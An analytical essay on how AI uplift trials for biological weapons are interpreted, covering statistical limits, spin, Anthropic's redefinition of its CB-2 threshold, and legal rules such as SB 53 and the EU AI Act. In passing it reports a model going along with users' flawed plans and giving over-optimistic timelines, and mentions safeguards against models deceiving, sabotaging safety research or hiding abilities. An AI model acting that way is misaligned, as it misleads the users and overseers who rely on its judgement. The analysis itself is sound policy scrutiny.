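Marcus is right about the main comparison, but some of his other evidence is weaker. He pointed out that four of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, against one of 25 without it, but a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about 17 percent of the time. He also compared the GPT-4 group doing better on all five tasks by this measure to five coins landing the same way up. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent as coin tosses are.

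Neither side's answer would settle whether the uplift was small, because the biologists' measured rise is 0.88 points with or without the correction. If that result only just reached significance, its 95 percent interval would extend to about 1.9 points. Amazon later adopted a margin of a tenth of the scale, which is 0.9 points on OpenAI's scale. The measured rise was almost exactly that large, so the interval's upper limit was above the margin, and the study could not have supported "no material uplift" in Amazon's sense.

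OpenAI was fairly open about this. It wrote that GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats", and that in safety testing a missed danger could be much worse than a false alarm. Other people's summaries were less careful. The news item *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* reported that GPT-4 was "no more risky than online search". A forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, though its text noted that the study was too small to detect small effects.

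RAND's study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), came out in the same month. It used red teams, groups of people who play the attacker. As Walsh describes it, 15 teams of three planned a biological attack in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, two teams had the internet and a chatbot, with a different chatbot for each team. Assessors found no significant difference between the scores of teams with and without a chatbot, and judged none of the plans likely to succeed. RAND's summary says that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

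"Measurably" is accurate, but whether a difference is measurable depends on the study as much as on the models. About four teams used each chatbot, and some struggled to get past the safety features, so the study partly tested the refusals. Partway through, the researchers added a team with long experience of language models, and it scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. They concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. That may be true, but when skill varies so much between teams, a handful of teams is too few to detect a moderate effect from anything else, including chatbots.

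A trial that produces no workable plans also puts only an upper limit on the success rate. If none of eight teams with a chatbot succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 31 percent, because at that rate all eight would fail about one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of attempts, so it would take about 300 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 1 percent. The rule also applies to Anthropic's small planning trial, in which every participant made critical failures.

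In December 2025, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, posted a much smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common, harmless procedure over three days. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. The AI group's success rate was three times as high, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With one success in the internet group, even four out of five in the AI group would not have reached significance.

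The paper says the study lacked the power to yield statistically significant results, and it describes the results as consistent with uplift. It reports that three of the five people without AI had succeeded after two attempts, but it describes only two successes, one on the first attempt and one on the second. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which would tend to hide any advantage from AI.

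Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, because people and settings vary too much and trials will nearly always be small. They would rather record in detail where participants get stuck and how they use the model. That may well be the better way to find out how AI helps and where a safeguard might interrupt that help. But a developer that takes this advice can't show that uplift is below a margin, because ten detailed case histories can't rule out a danger, even though they can reveal one.

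They also recommend choosing a procedure that almost nobody can complete without AI, since uplift can't show up if most of the comparison group succeeds. But the 153-person trial shows that when almost nobody succeeds in either group, the ratio between their success rates becomes very uncertain. A task that about a third of people could do unaided would leave room for improvement and still produce enough successes to compare the groups.

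### Trials that did find uplift

Newer trials on computer-based ("in silico") tasks have produced clear positive results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with access to language models to novices with only the internet, across several sets of biology questions. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. The 95 percent interval was about 2.6 to 6.9, so even the low end is more than double. Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, says the novices with AI outperformed trained experts on several of the question sets.

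Experts have benefited as well. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet on a planning task. The difference was statistically significant, but Anthropic judged none of the plans fully viable.

These results don't contradict the laboratory trial, which set very different tasks. Novices may also fail to notice when a model's advice is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often gave incorrect answers on one of the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

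But the contrast limits what a developer can say. "Studies have found no significant uplift" is false if it refers to all the studies, and misleading if it refers only to laboratory work by novices in 2025 without saying so. None of the trials tested trained biologists with AI in a laboratory, so a null result for novices does little to address Jens Kuhn's concern, which was about skilled people.

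### What medicine learned about "spin"

Medical researchers have long studied how people write about null results. They call reporting "spin" if it makes a treatment look beneficial although the main result was not statistically significant, whatever the writer's motive. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) examined 72 trial reports whose main result was clearly identified and not significant, selected from 616 published in December 2006. The conclusions of 58 percent of the abstracts contained spin. Global Family Doctor's *How much spin is there with nonsignificant results?* notes that more than 40 percent of the papers had spin in at least two sections of the main text, and advises doctors to be cautious about authors' own interpretations.

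Boutron and colleagues counted it as spin to treat a non-significant result as proof that two treatments work equally well. Although drug researchers usually want to find an effect and an AI developer would rather not find uplift, the developer makes the same mistake when it turns "no significant difference" into "no uplift".

The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes a later trial in which Boutron's team gave 300 clinicians an abstract of a cancer trial with a non-significant main result. Half were randomly assigned a version with spin and half a version without it. Those who read the version with spin rated the treatment about 0.7 points more beneficial on a scale of 0 to 10. That is a small shift, but the readers included authors and reviewers of clinical trials, and the abstract contained the results. An official who has only a developer's sentence,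 without the results, is probably easier to mislead.

Spin can also spread from a paper to its press coverage. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* followed medical trials from journals to newspapers and found that spin in a press release was closely associated with spin in the conclusion of the paper's abstract. If the same is true of AI, the summary sentence in a system card needs more care than any other, because spokespeople and journalists are likely to start from it.

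### The strongest sentence for each kind of evidence

Each sentence below is the most a developer can claim from the evidence. Each assumes that the developer also names the people tested, the task, the baseline and the model version, since a trial on students provides little evidence about virologists. "D" is a margin that the developer fixed before seeing the result.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it permits |
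|---|---|
| No trial with people | "We have not measured uplift." |
| Scores on knowledge tests | "The model scored X and experts scored Y. We do not know how much this would help a person." |
| Specialists' judgement after probing the model | "N specialists who tested the model judged that it would give little help, for these reasons." |
| A pilot with about ten people | "We could not tell whether the model helps." |
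| No successes in n attempts with the model | "Nobody succeeded. The true success rate could be as high as 3 ÷ n." |
| A non-significant difference, with an upper limit above D | "We found no clear difference, but we cannot exclude an increase as large as U." |
| An upper limit below D, with the interval including zero | "Any uplift on this task was smaller than D." |
| An interval wholly between zero and D | "The model helped people, by less than D." |
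| An interval wholly above D | "The model gave meaningful uplift on this task." |
| An upper limit below D, but for an older model | "Any uplift from the earlier model was smaller than D. We have not tested this one with people." |

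## Judging a statement after its definition has changed

Changing a definition can leave later readers unsure what an earlier statement claimed, even if the evidence supported that statement when it was written. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. The change is unusually easy to check because Anthropic printed the old and new wording side by side. Twelve days later, it published its verdict on a model that seems to fall below the new threshold but above the old one.

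### The old wording and the new

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) described the danger as moderately resourced attackers, perhaps with expert support, making and using a novel weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to "already well-resourced actors" in producing such weapons, or give novices enough help to develop them. It rated the risk low, "but with substantial uncertainty". The only safeguard it listed against this threat was to keep monitoring what its models could do, though its filters against known weapons were already running.

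By April the policy had reached version 3.1, which set the threshold at models able to "significantly help threat actors" obtain and deploy weapons on that scale. Anthropic cleared Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing which hypotheses to pursue. It then cleared Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* summed up the biology verdict by saying that Anthropic had been comfortable with Mythos "and this is weaker, so there you go".

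In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic also admitted that the threshold was flawed because, read literally, it covered help that many models already gave. The company said it would probably revise the wording.

It had done so by 28 May, the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. Under version 3.3 of the policy, a model crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. That means a well-resourced team could use the model to do the whole job instead of having to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to footnotes, "a small number" means something like hundreds, and the team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs.

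| Part | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 | Effect on a model's chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help required | Significant help | Replacing a world-leading specialist | Lower |
| Task | Obtaining and deploying a weapon | Everything from design to use | Probably lower |
| Attackers | "Threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with experts | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Unclear |
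| Harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Higher |
| Baseline | — | A world with the AI models of 2023 | Higher, if the alternative was today's models |

The effect of the change in attackers is unclear because a richer team can get further with a given model but also needs it less.

Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always intended. It believed that its earlier arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one. This is mostly right, since a model that can't significantly help a team of experts can hardly replace the best expert in the field. An earlier argument would no longer be enough if it relied only on the level of harm, meaning that the model could not help with anything much worse than COVID-19. But Anthropic's published reasons were about the models' scientific judgement, so they still apply.

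The argument shows only that models cleared under the old wording stay cleared under the new one. A model cleared under the new wording might still have failed the old one, because a model can help people a great deal without replacing anybody. Anthropic did not claim otherwise.

Anthropic relied on its argument immediately. It ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8, without specialist probing or trials with people, and applied its conclusion about Mythos Preview to Opus 4.8 because it was the weaker model overall. Its first verdict under the new wording therefore rested on evidence it had gathered and judged under the old wording.

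### What Anthropic found in Mythos 5

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two are the same model, but only Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, without those safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and placed Mythos 5 near the threshold.

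Its strongest evidence for crossing came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in language model use to design a defence for a crop. Three were plant pathology specialists and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

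Anthropic inferred that access to the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. The new wording is about exactly this effect. The exercise is a good reason to worry about it, but six teams are too few to show whether it occurred. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Anthropic also described no teams working without the model, so readers can't tell how far ahead the specialists would normally have been.

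Other evidence also suggested that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. Earlier models had done worse on one automated test when Anthropic gave them extra data that could mislead them, which the company had taken as a sign of poor judgement. Mythos 5 did not do worse, and Anthropic counted that as evidence that it had crossed. Specialists who tested the model called it the strongest they had evaluated.

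As evidence against Mythos 5 having crossed the threshold, Anthropic said that the model reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely produced anything reviewers thought was new. It also said the model tended to go along with a user's plan even after spotting a flaw in it, and gave over-optimistic timelines that reviewers repeatedly forced it to withdraw. Anthropic added that models usually do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that people needed a lot of skill in both science and using language models to get the best out of this one.

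These are reasonable grounds for saying Mythos 5 could not replace a leading specialist across a whole project, but much weaker grounds for saying it could not help one.

### Whether the old wording would have covered it

Under version 3.1, the test was whether a model could "significantly help threat actors". Anthropic's sentence about Mythos 5 also uses "significantly", but with "uplift" in place of "help". In the same document, Anthropic wrote that the model could probably speed up expert teams developing novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It also ran a chemical weapons trial in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet, and reported "significant uplift" for the group with the model over the internet group.

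Someone could defend a verdict of "not crossed" under the old wording with three arguments. One is that Anthropic mentioned well-resourced attackers, not the moderately resourced ones in the old threshold. This argument is weak because moderately resourced teams were only an example in that threshold.

Another argument is that the help was not enough to produce a weapon. In a trial with five teams of three, participants reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but less in acquiring and producing what they would need, and testing found critical gaps in every plan. Those gaps are relevant because the old wording covered deploying a weapon as well as getting one. But that wording required only significant help, and people can get significant help with a project that still fails.

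The best argument is about the level of harm. The old wording applied only to weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and Anthropic did not specify how much damage it had in mind when it said Mythos 5 could uplift attackers. The model may help experts with novel weapons but not with ones that destructive. Outsiders can't tell from what Anthropic has published.

So Mythos 5 probably met the old threshold as written, and the main doubt is about scale. This is less alarming than it sounds because, by Anthropic's own account in April, many weaker models already met the old wording, read literally. A threshold that nearly every model crosses can't help anyone decide what to do about a new model. It would be more useful to know whether Mythos 5 crossed the threshold Anthropic had in mind in April, but the company did not publish that threshold.

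### A moved threshold or a better sentence

The timing gives reason for suspicion, because a model that Anthropic released on 9 June must already have existed in some form when the company explained the new wording on 28 May. The most important change also made the threshold harder to cross. And Anthropic kept the phrase "significantly help" in CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, where its safeguards were already in place and the verdict mattered less. It is hard to see why the phrase would be too loose for only one of the two thresholds.

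The February report supports this reading less than it appears to. Anthropic cleared Opus 4.6 because the model could not provide uplift to well-resourced attackers, and it also cleared Mythos 5, which could. But a model that gives no uplift at all would be cleared under almost any definition, so the reason Anthropic gave in February did not commit it to saying that any model which did give uplift had crossed the threshold.

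Good evidence also supports the kinder reading. Anthropic had announced in April that the sentence needed work. The revision made two parts of the threshold easier to cross, by lowering the level of harm and by fixing a baseline in 2023. A company that only wanted to clear a model would have had no reason to do either. Even before the change, Anthropic's published reasons for clearing Mythos Preview concerned the kind of judgement a leading scientist would supply. Anthropic also set out the evidence against its own verdict on Mythos 5 in enough detail for outsiders to dispute the verdict.

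Both readings seem partly right. Version 3.3 is better worded, but it also requires a model to give more help before it crosses the threshold. "Clarification" is a fair description of the footnotes but too mild for the change from "help" to "substitute". All of this can be explained without assuming bad faith. A note dated before Anthropic began testing Mythos 5 that records what the company then meant by "significantly help" would do much to settle the matter. A verifier with access to internal records could report whether such a note exists without revealing anything dangerous.

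The new wording is also imprecise. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not replace "most forms of world-class human expertise", but thought it might now replace experts in a few areas. Version 3.3 doesn't specify how many areas would be enough. If the next model can replace experts in half the areas, Anthropic will have to decide whether that is enough after seeing the results.

### What the company did regardless of the verdict

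Despite the verdict, Anthropic released Fable 5 with new filters that restrict advanced biological research. In its own apps, a question that triggers the filters goes to an older Opus model. Anthropic also started a scheme to give vetted users access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. Even so, it thought that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have "a significant chance" of accessing the unfiltered abilities, for example by stealing the model's weights.

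Between February and June, the verdict stayed at "not crossed" and the risk at "low", but Anthropic went from monitoring its models to blocking some of their uses. A reader who followed only the verdict would have missed this change. Anthropic did write in June that the risk was higher than for any previous model, which is more informative than "low".

In July Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 5 because it did not exceed Mythos 5's chemical and biological risk, and "therefore" gave it the same protections as Opus 4.8. As stated, this reasoning is missing a step, because Anthropic had thought Mythos 5's biological abilities risky enough to need filters beyond those on Opus 4.8. A model no riskier than Mythos 5 could still need those filters. Opus 5 may well be much safer than Mythos 5, but Anthropic would need to say so for the conclusion to follow.

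In September Anthropic applied the substitution wording to Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 and cleared both. In October it cleared Haiku 5.5 by comparing it with them. None of these decisions shows whether the models would have been cleared under version 3.1.

### When vague wording leads to more caution

OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which is meaningful help to novices, is as loose as Anthropic's old wording but has had the opposite effect. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the model as High and applied the extra safeguards, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give such help. It has since treated other models as High on the same precautionary basis.

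When a definition is vague, the verdict can depend on how a company resolves doubt. OpenAI resolved it in favour of more protection. Anthropic does the same for known weapons, writing that it would treat Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". In the same document, it handled doubt differently for novel weapons, placing the model near the threshold but concluding that it had not crossed it.

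Precautionary classification is good for safety as long as the safeguards work, but it makes the statement almost impossible to check later. Whether or not a model turns out to help novices, the result won't contradict OpenAI, because it treated the model as High without claiming that the model was harmful. A company that switches on the protections by default also has less reason to find out whether it needed them. Anthropic explained in the Opus 4.8 system card that it had focused on improving its CB-2 tests and left the CB-1 tests as they were, because it already applied CB-1 protections by default. That was a sensible choice, but it means nobody learns how much the models help novices.

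The classification could also become awkward to withdraw. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, and if it removes a model from the High category under the new version, a lack of definitive evidence won't be a good enough reason, because OpenAI classified the model as High without that evidence.

### Ways out of an old statement

When a company's reassurance starts to look wrong, the company can often defend it without saying anything false. The five ways to do this described below all have honest uses, and the examples show how each one works, not that anybody used it to deceive.

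- Redefining the word is the plainest. After Anthropic replaced "significantly help" with "functionally substitute", it could say that Mythos 5 significantly uplifts attackers and, in the same paragraph, that it had not crossed the threshold.
- Moving the baseline is harder to notice. Version 3.3 sets the comparison in a world with the AI models of 2023. When Anthropic discussed the chance of a state getting hold of Mythos 5's unfiltered abilities, it compared that risk with the risk from "other models currently generally available on the market". Each comparison is legitimate in its place. But anyone who offers the market comparison as an answer to the threshold question has moved the baseline by three years.
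- A company can retreat to a narrower actor or task. The example of an attacker in version 3.1 was a team with expert support. Yet Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview was that uplift was limited for attackers *without* the ability to develop such weapons, and it left the effect on people with existing expertise as an uncertainty in brackets. The brackets held the very people whom the threshold gave as its example.
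- It can answer for a different version of the model. In Anthropic's trials of Mythos 5 with people, participants used an earlier version from which the company had removed the safety training. It did not compare that version directly with the final one, though it expected their abilities to be broadly similar. If the final model proved more dangerous, the company could truthfully reply that its specialists had tested something else.
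- Finally, it can shift the burden of proof. With Claude Opus 4, in Anthropic's *System card* (2025), doubt was enough to bring in stricter protections. A year later the company could not confidently rule out CB-2 for Mythos 5, and its verdict was "not crossed".

A changed test can be an improvement even if it looks like a retreat to a narrower task. Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview at one automated prediction task, which cast doubt on the claim that Opus 4.8 was no more capable. Anthropic then added a measure that counted only the highest-scoring candidates, and Opus 4.8 did worse on it. The company argued that people would develop only the best candidates, which makes sense, but it chose the measure after seeing the result. In its favour, Anthropic kept the measure for Mythos 5 and reported that the model beat every earlier one on it. A reader who suspects a company of changing a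 test to suit itself can check whether it keeps using the new test and reports unfavourable results.

### A procedure for old statements

The same steps work for a journalist checking a quotation and for an official deciding whether a company misled anyone.

1. Record the exact sentence, its date and the version of the document. On 25 June Anthropic changed the executive summary of the Mythos 5 system card to describe the risk from the model's own misaligned behaviour as "very low" instead of "low", to match the body of the document. Anyone who had quoted the summary in the first sixteen days was quoting an adjective that Anthropic no longer stood by.
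2. Find the definition in force on that date, with its footnotes. The policy now on the company's website may be a later one. In version 3.3 the footnotes contain the baseline, the level of harm and the attackers' budget, so the main sentence would mislead anybody who read it alone.
3. List the evidence that the developer had at the time. Later evidence can show that the statement was false, but only the evidence of the day can show whether it was reasonable. Corrections belong in a separate column. Anthropic later found some tool errors in its tests of Opus 4.8, for example, and published revised scores, which differed only slightly.
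4. Judge that evidence under the old wording and again under the new one. If the answers agree, the change of definition doesn't matter for this statement, however suspicious it looks. If they differ, the reader needs both.
5. Write down what the published evidence can't decide, and what would decide it.

The table below shows the results of applying the procedure to CB-2. The last two columns are judgements based on what Anthropic has published, and someone with access to the withheld evidence might judge differently.

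| Model | Wording in force | Anthropic's verdict | Under "significantly help" | Under "functionally substitute" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Old | Not crossed | Not met | Not met |
| Mythos Preview, April | Old | Not crossed | Cannot decide | Not met |
| Opus 4.7, April | Old | Not crossed | Cannot decide | Not met |
| Opus 4.8, May | New | Not crossed | Cannot decide | Not met |
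| Mythos 5, June | New | Not crossed, but near the border | Probably met | Probably not met |
| Opus 5, July | New | Not crossed | Cannot decide | Probably not met |
| Mythos 5.1, September | New | Not crossed | Probably met | Probably not met |
| Opus 5.5, September | New | Not crossed | Cannot decide | Probably not met |

Mythos Preview's status under the old wording is undecided because Anthropic did not know how far the model would speed up people who already had expertise. A trial with such people could settle the question. The status of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is also undecided, since Anthropic cleared both by comparing them with Mythos Preview.

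Whether Opus 5 meets the old wording is undecided for a different reason. Anthropic showed only that Opus 5 is no riskier than Mythos 5. This is evidence that Opus 5 does not meet the new wording, since Mythos 5 probably did not. But Mythos 5 probably did meet the old wording, and a model that is no riskier might or might not meet it. Deciding would require a lower bound on how much Opus 5 can help an expert team, and Anthropic's comparison gives only an upper bound.

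Quoting a row requires care when its last two columns differ. In October 2026 a spokesperson could truthfully say that Anthropic has never found a Claude model to have crossed CB-2, and most listeners would assume that "crossed CB-2" had meant the same thing all year. A fair record of the Mythos 5 verdict would need about three sentences: "On 9 June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. The published evidence narrowly supports this under the definition in force that day. Under the definition that Anthropic had replaced that spring, the model had probably crossed CB-2, unless the weapons it could help with were no worse than COVID-19."

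## What the law can enforce

A reassurance is usually easier to attack in court as misleading or unsupported than as false. It is misleading if it left out something important, and unsupported if the developer had no good evidence for it. To prove that "no meaningful uplift" was false, a challenger would have to establish what the developer meant by "meaningful" and then show that the model's true uplift exceeded that threshold. The developer holds most of the evidence on both points, and under some laws it can defend itself by showing that it honestly and reasonably believed what it wrote.

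### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it, according to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The rule seems to cover a spokesperson's email to a newspaper as well as a system card, because it isn't limited to formal documents.

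The law makes an exception only if the developer spoke "in good faith" and what it said was "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that sincerely believed its model was harmless but had never tested it would meet the first condition but probably not the second. Courts usually expect whoever relies on an exception to prove that it applies, which would help a challenger here, but the statute doesn't settle the point.

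The statement must also be about catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. The definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. For biology, that incident must involve the model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon. The definition also excludes some public information. A model could therefore give a novice a great deal of uplift without creating a catastrophic risk under the statute, if its help was only as good as a competent student's. OpenAI might argue that its remark about Kevin Esvelt's chat was not about catastrophic risk, because it referred to "real-world harm" without specifying its scale.

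The statute also uses vague qualifiers. It doesn't define "material" or "materially", so a court would have to decide how much a model must contribute before its contribution counts.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Legislators added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban on misleading statements, but the penalty section doesn't cover them.

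Other parts of SB 53 may do more than the ban to expose a bad reassurance. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so an attorney general who doubted a statement from 2026 could still ask for the evidence behind it in 2030.

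The statute also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. The people who ran a biological test are the most likely to notice if the published summary doesn't match the results.

SB 53 does not require precise thresholds. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", and a framework that used "significantly help" as its threshold wording would appear to satisfy that. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This creates a dated record of changes like Anthropic's revision of CB-2, although the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material.

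### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. An early dispute over that duty depended on how a company had worded a threshold, though it concerned cyberattacks rather than biology.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it treated as High risk for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and so had broken a commitment that was now legally binding.

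OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that the group had misread the framework, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with the model, which explained that the safeguards were necessary only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but it had no definitive way to measure it, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts.

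The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not accept that the rule was unclear.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty or ruling on the allegation appears to have become public since, so nobody knows whether a court would accept OpenAI's reading.

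The good-faith exception would be of limited use to OpenAI here. It protects statements, including statements about compliance, but failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, and the text contains no good-faith exception for that. OpenAI's better defence is that the rule is ambiguous. If two readings are reasonable and the company followed one of them, an attorney general would struggle to prove a breach.

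It seems hard to justify giving a company this advantage for its own poor drafting. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and they could treat a safety framework the same way, but SB 53 does not require this. A company could make the same argument about a biological threshold based on "meaningful" help to novices. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company was treating the model as High for biology too, with the corresponding safeguards, so the argument didn't arise for biology.

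### New York, Illinois and the European Union

SB 53 has inspired similar legislation in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it doesn't govern reassurances issued before then. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, prohibited developers from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents it required. That rule would have been harder to enforce than California's, because a challenger would have had to prove what the company knew. It would also have done less about remarks to journalists. Legislators later amended the Act, so the 2025 wording is a poor guide to what a court will apply. The amended version allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

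Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028. California's legislature considered audits and dropped them. An auditor who can see withheld evidence could find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework. But if the framework refers only to "significant" help, without saying how much that is, the auditor's report will have the same weakness as a verifier's "we agree".

The European Union comes closer to requiring a definition. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600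 million, which is a much more serious threat than California's.

Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter requires signatories to define tiers of biological weapons risk by what a model can do. The tiers must be "measurable", and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. A threshold of "meaningful" help to novices is not measurable until someone specifies how much help counts, so on a strict reading the Code rules out thresholds that leave this undefined. A company that said it measured meaningful help by asking a panel of experts would be giving a weak answer unless it had also told the experts how much help to look for.

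The Code doesn't set the margin, so a developer could define a measurable tier so high that no model would reach it for years. The Code also uses a vague adverb in its own description of the risk, which refers to "significantly" lowering the barriers for attackers.

The other limitation is that these rules mainly govern what developers tell the Commission. Signatories send it their frameworks and a report on each model, while the public may get only summaries. The Act allows fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", but only where a developer supplies it in response to the Commission's request, so a misleading sentence in a newspaper would not break that rule. The Commission could still compare the sentence with the measurable tier in the developer's private report.

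### What the law already requires of claims and opinions

Older laws on advertising, competition and investment cover a wider range of statements than the AI statutes, and courts have had longer to interpret them.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they make it. To challenge a developer's claim that a model gives no meaningful uplift, the FTC would have to show that the developer lacked adequate evidence for it. It wouldn't have to show that the model does give uplift, which would otherwise be the hardest part. The evidence required depends partly on what experts in the field would expect and how much harm a false claim could do, and both suggest a high standard for biological weapons.

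A company that says it has a particular kind of evidence must have evidence at least that strong. A developer that wrote "our trials show no meaningful uplift" after running only multiple-choice tests would break this rule even if its conclusion were right.

The FTC's rule covers claims likely to affect customers' choices. Few people subscribe to a chatbot because it won't help someone else build a weapon, so a developer could argue that the claim didn't matter to its customers. That argument would be weaker if a government department or a hospital had asked about biological risk before buying. A technical appendix would also be difficult to treat as advertising unless the company used it to promote the product. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, so the immediate result would probably be an order to stop.

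A company accused of making a false claim may defend it as puffery, praise too vague for a sensible buyer to rely on. In 2000 a federal appeals court decided that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own. But the court thought the slogan became misleading when it ran alongside advertisements that specifically compared sauce and dough. Pizza Hut, which had sued, still lost because it hadn't shown that the comparison affected customers. By the same reasoning, test results in a system card could give a vague adjective beside them a more definite meaning.

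In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a bank's directors had told minority shareholders that $42 a share was a "high" value for their stock. The Supreme Court held that such a statement could be false or misleading even though "high" is vague, because shareholders would expect directors to have facts behind it. "No meaningful uplift" seems closer to "high" than to the pizza slogan. The developer has run tests that its audience can't see, so people rely on its conclusion. "We take safety seriously" is much more likely to be puffery.

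A developer might instead write, "We believe our model gives no meaningful uplift." The Supreme Court explained how far such wording protects a speaker in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The government later sued it over payments from drug manufacturers. The Court decided that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong.

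But the Court also held that a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will normally assume that it has made some serious enquiry. The statement could mislead them if the company had consulted no lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. Similarly, a developer that says it believes its model gives no meaningful uplift could mislead if it had done no relevant tests, or if its own specialists had concluded the opposite.

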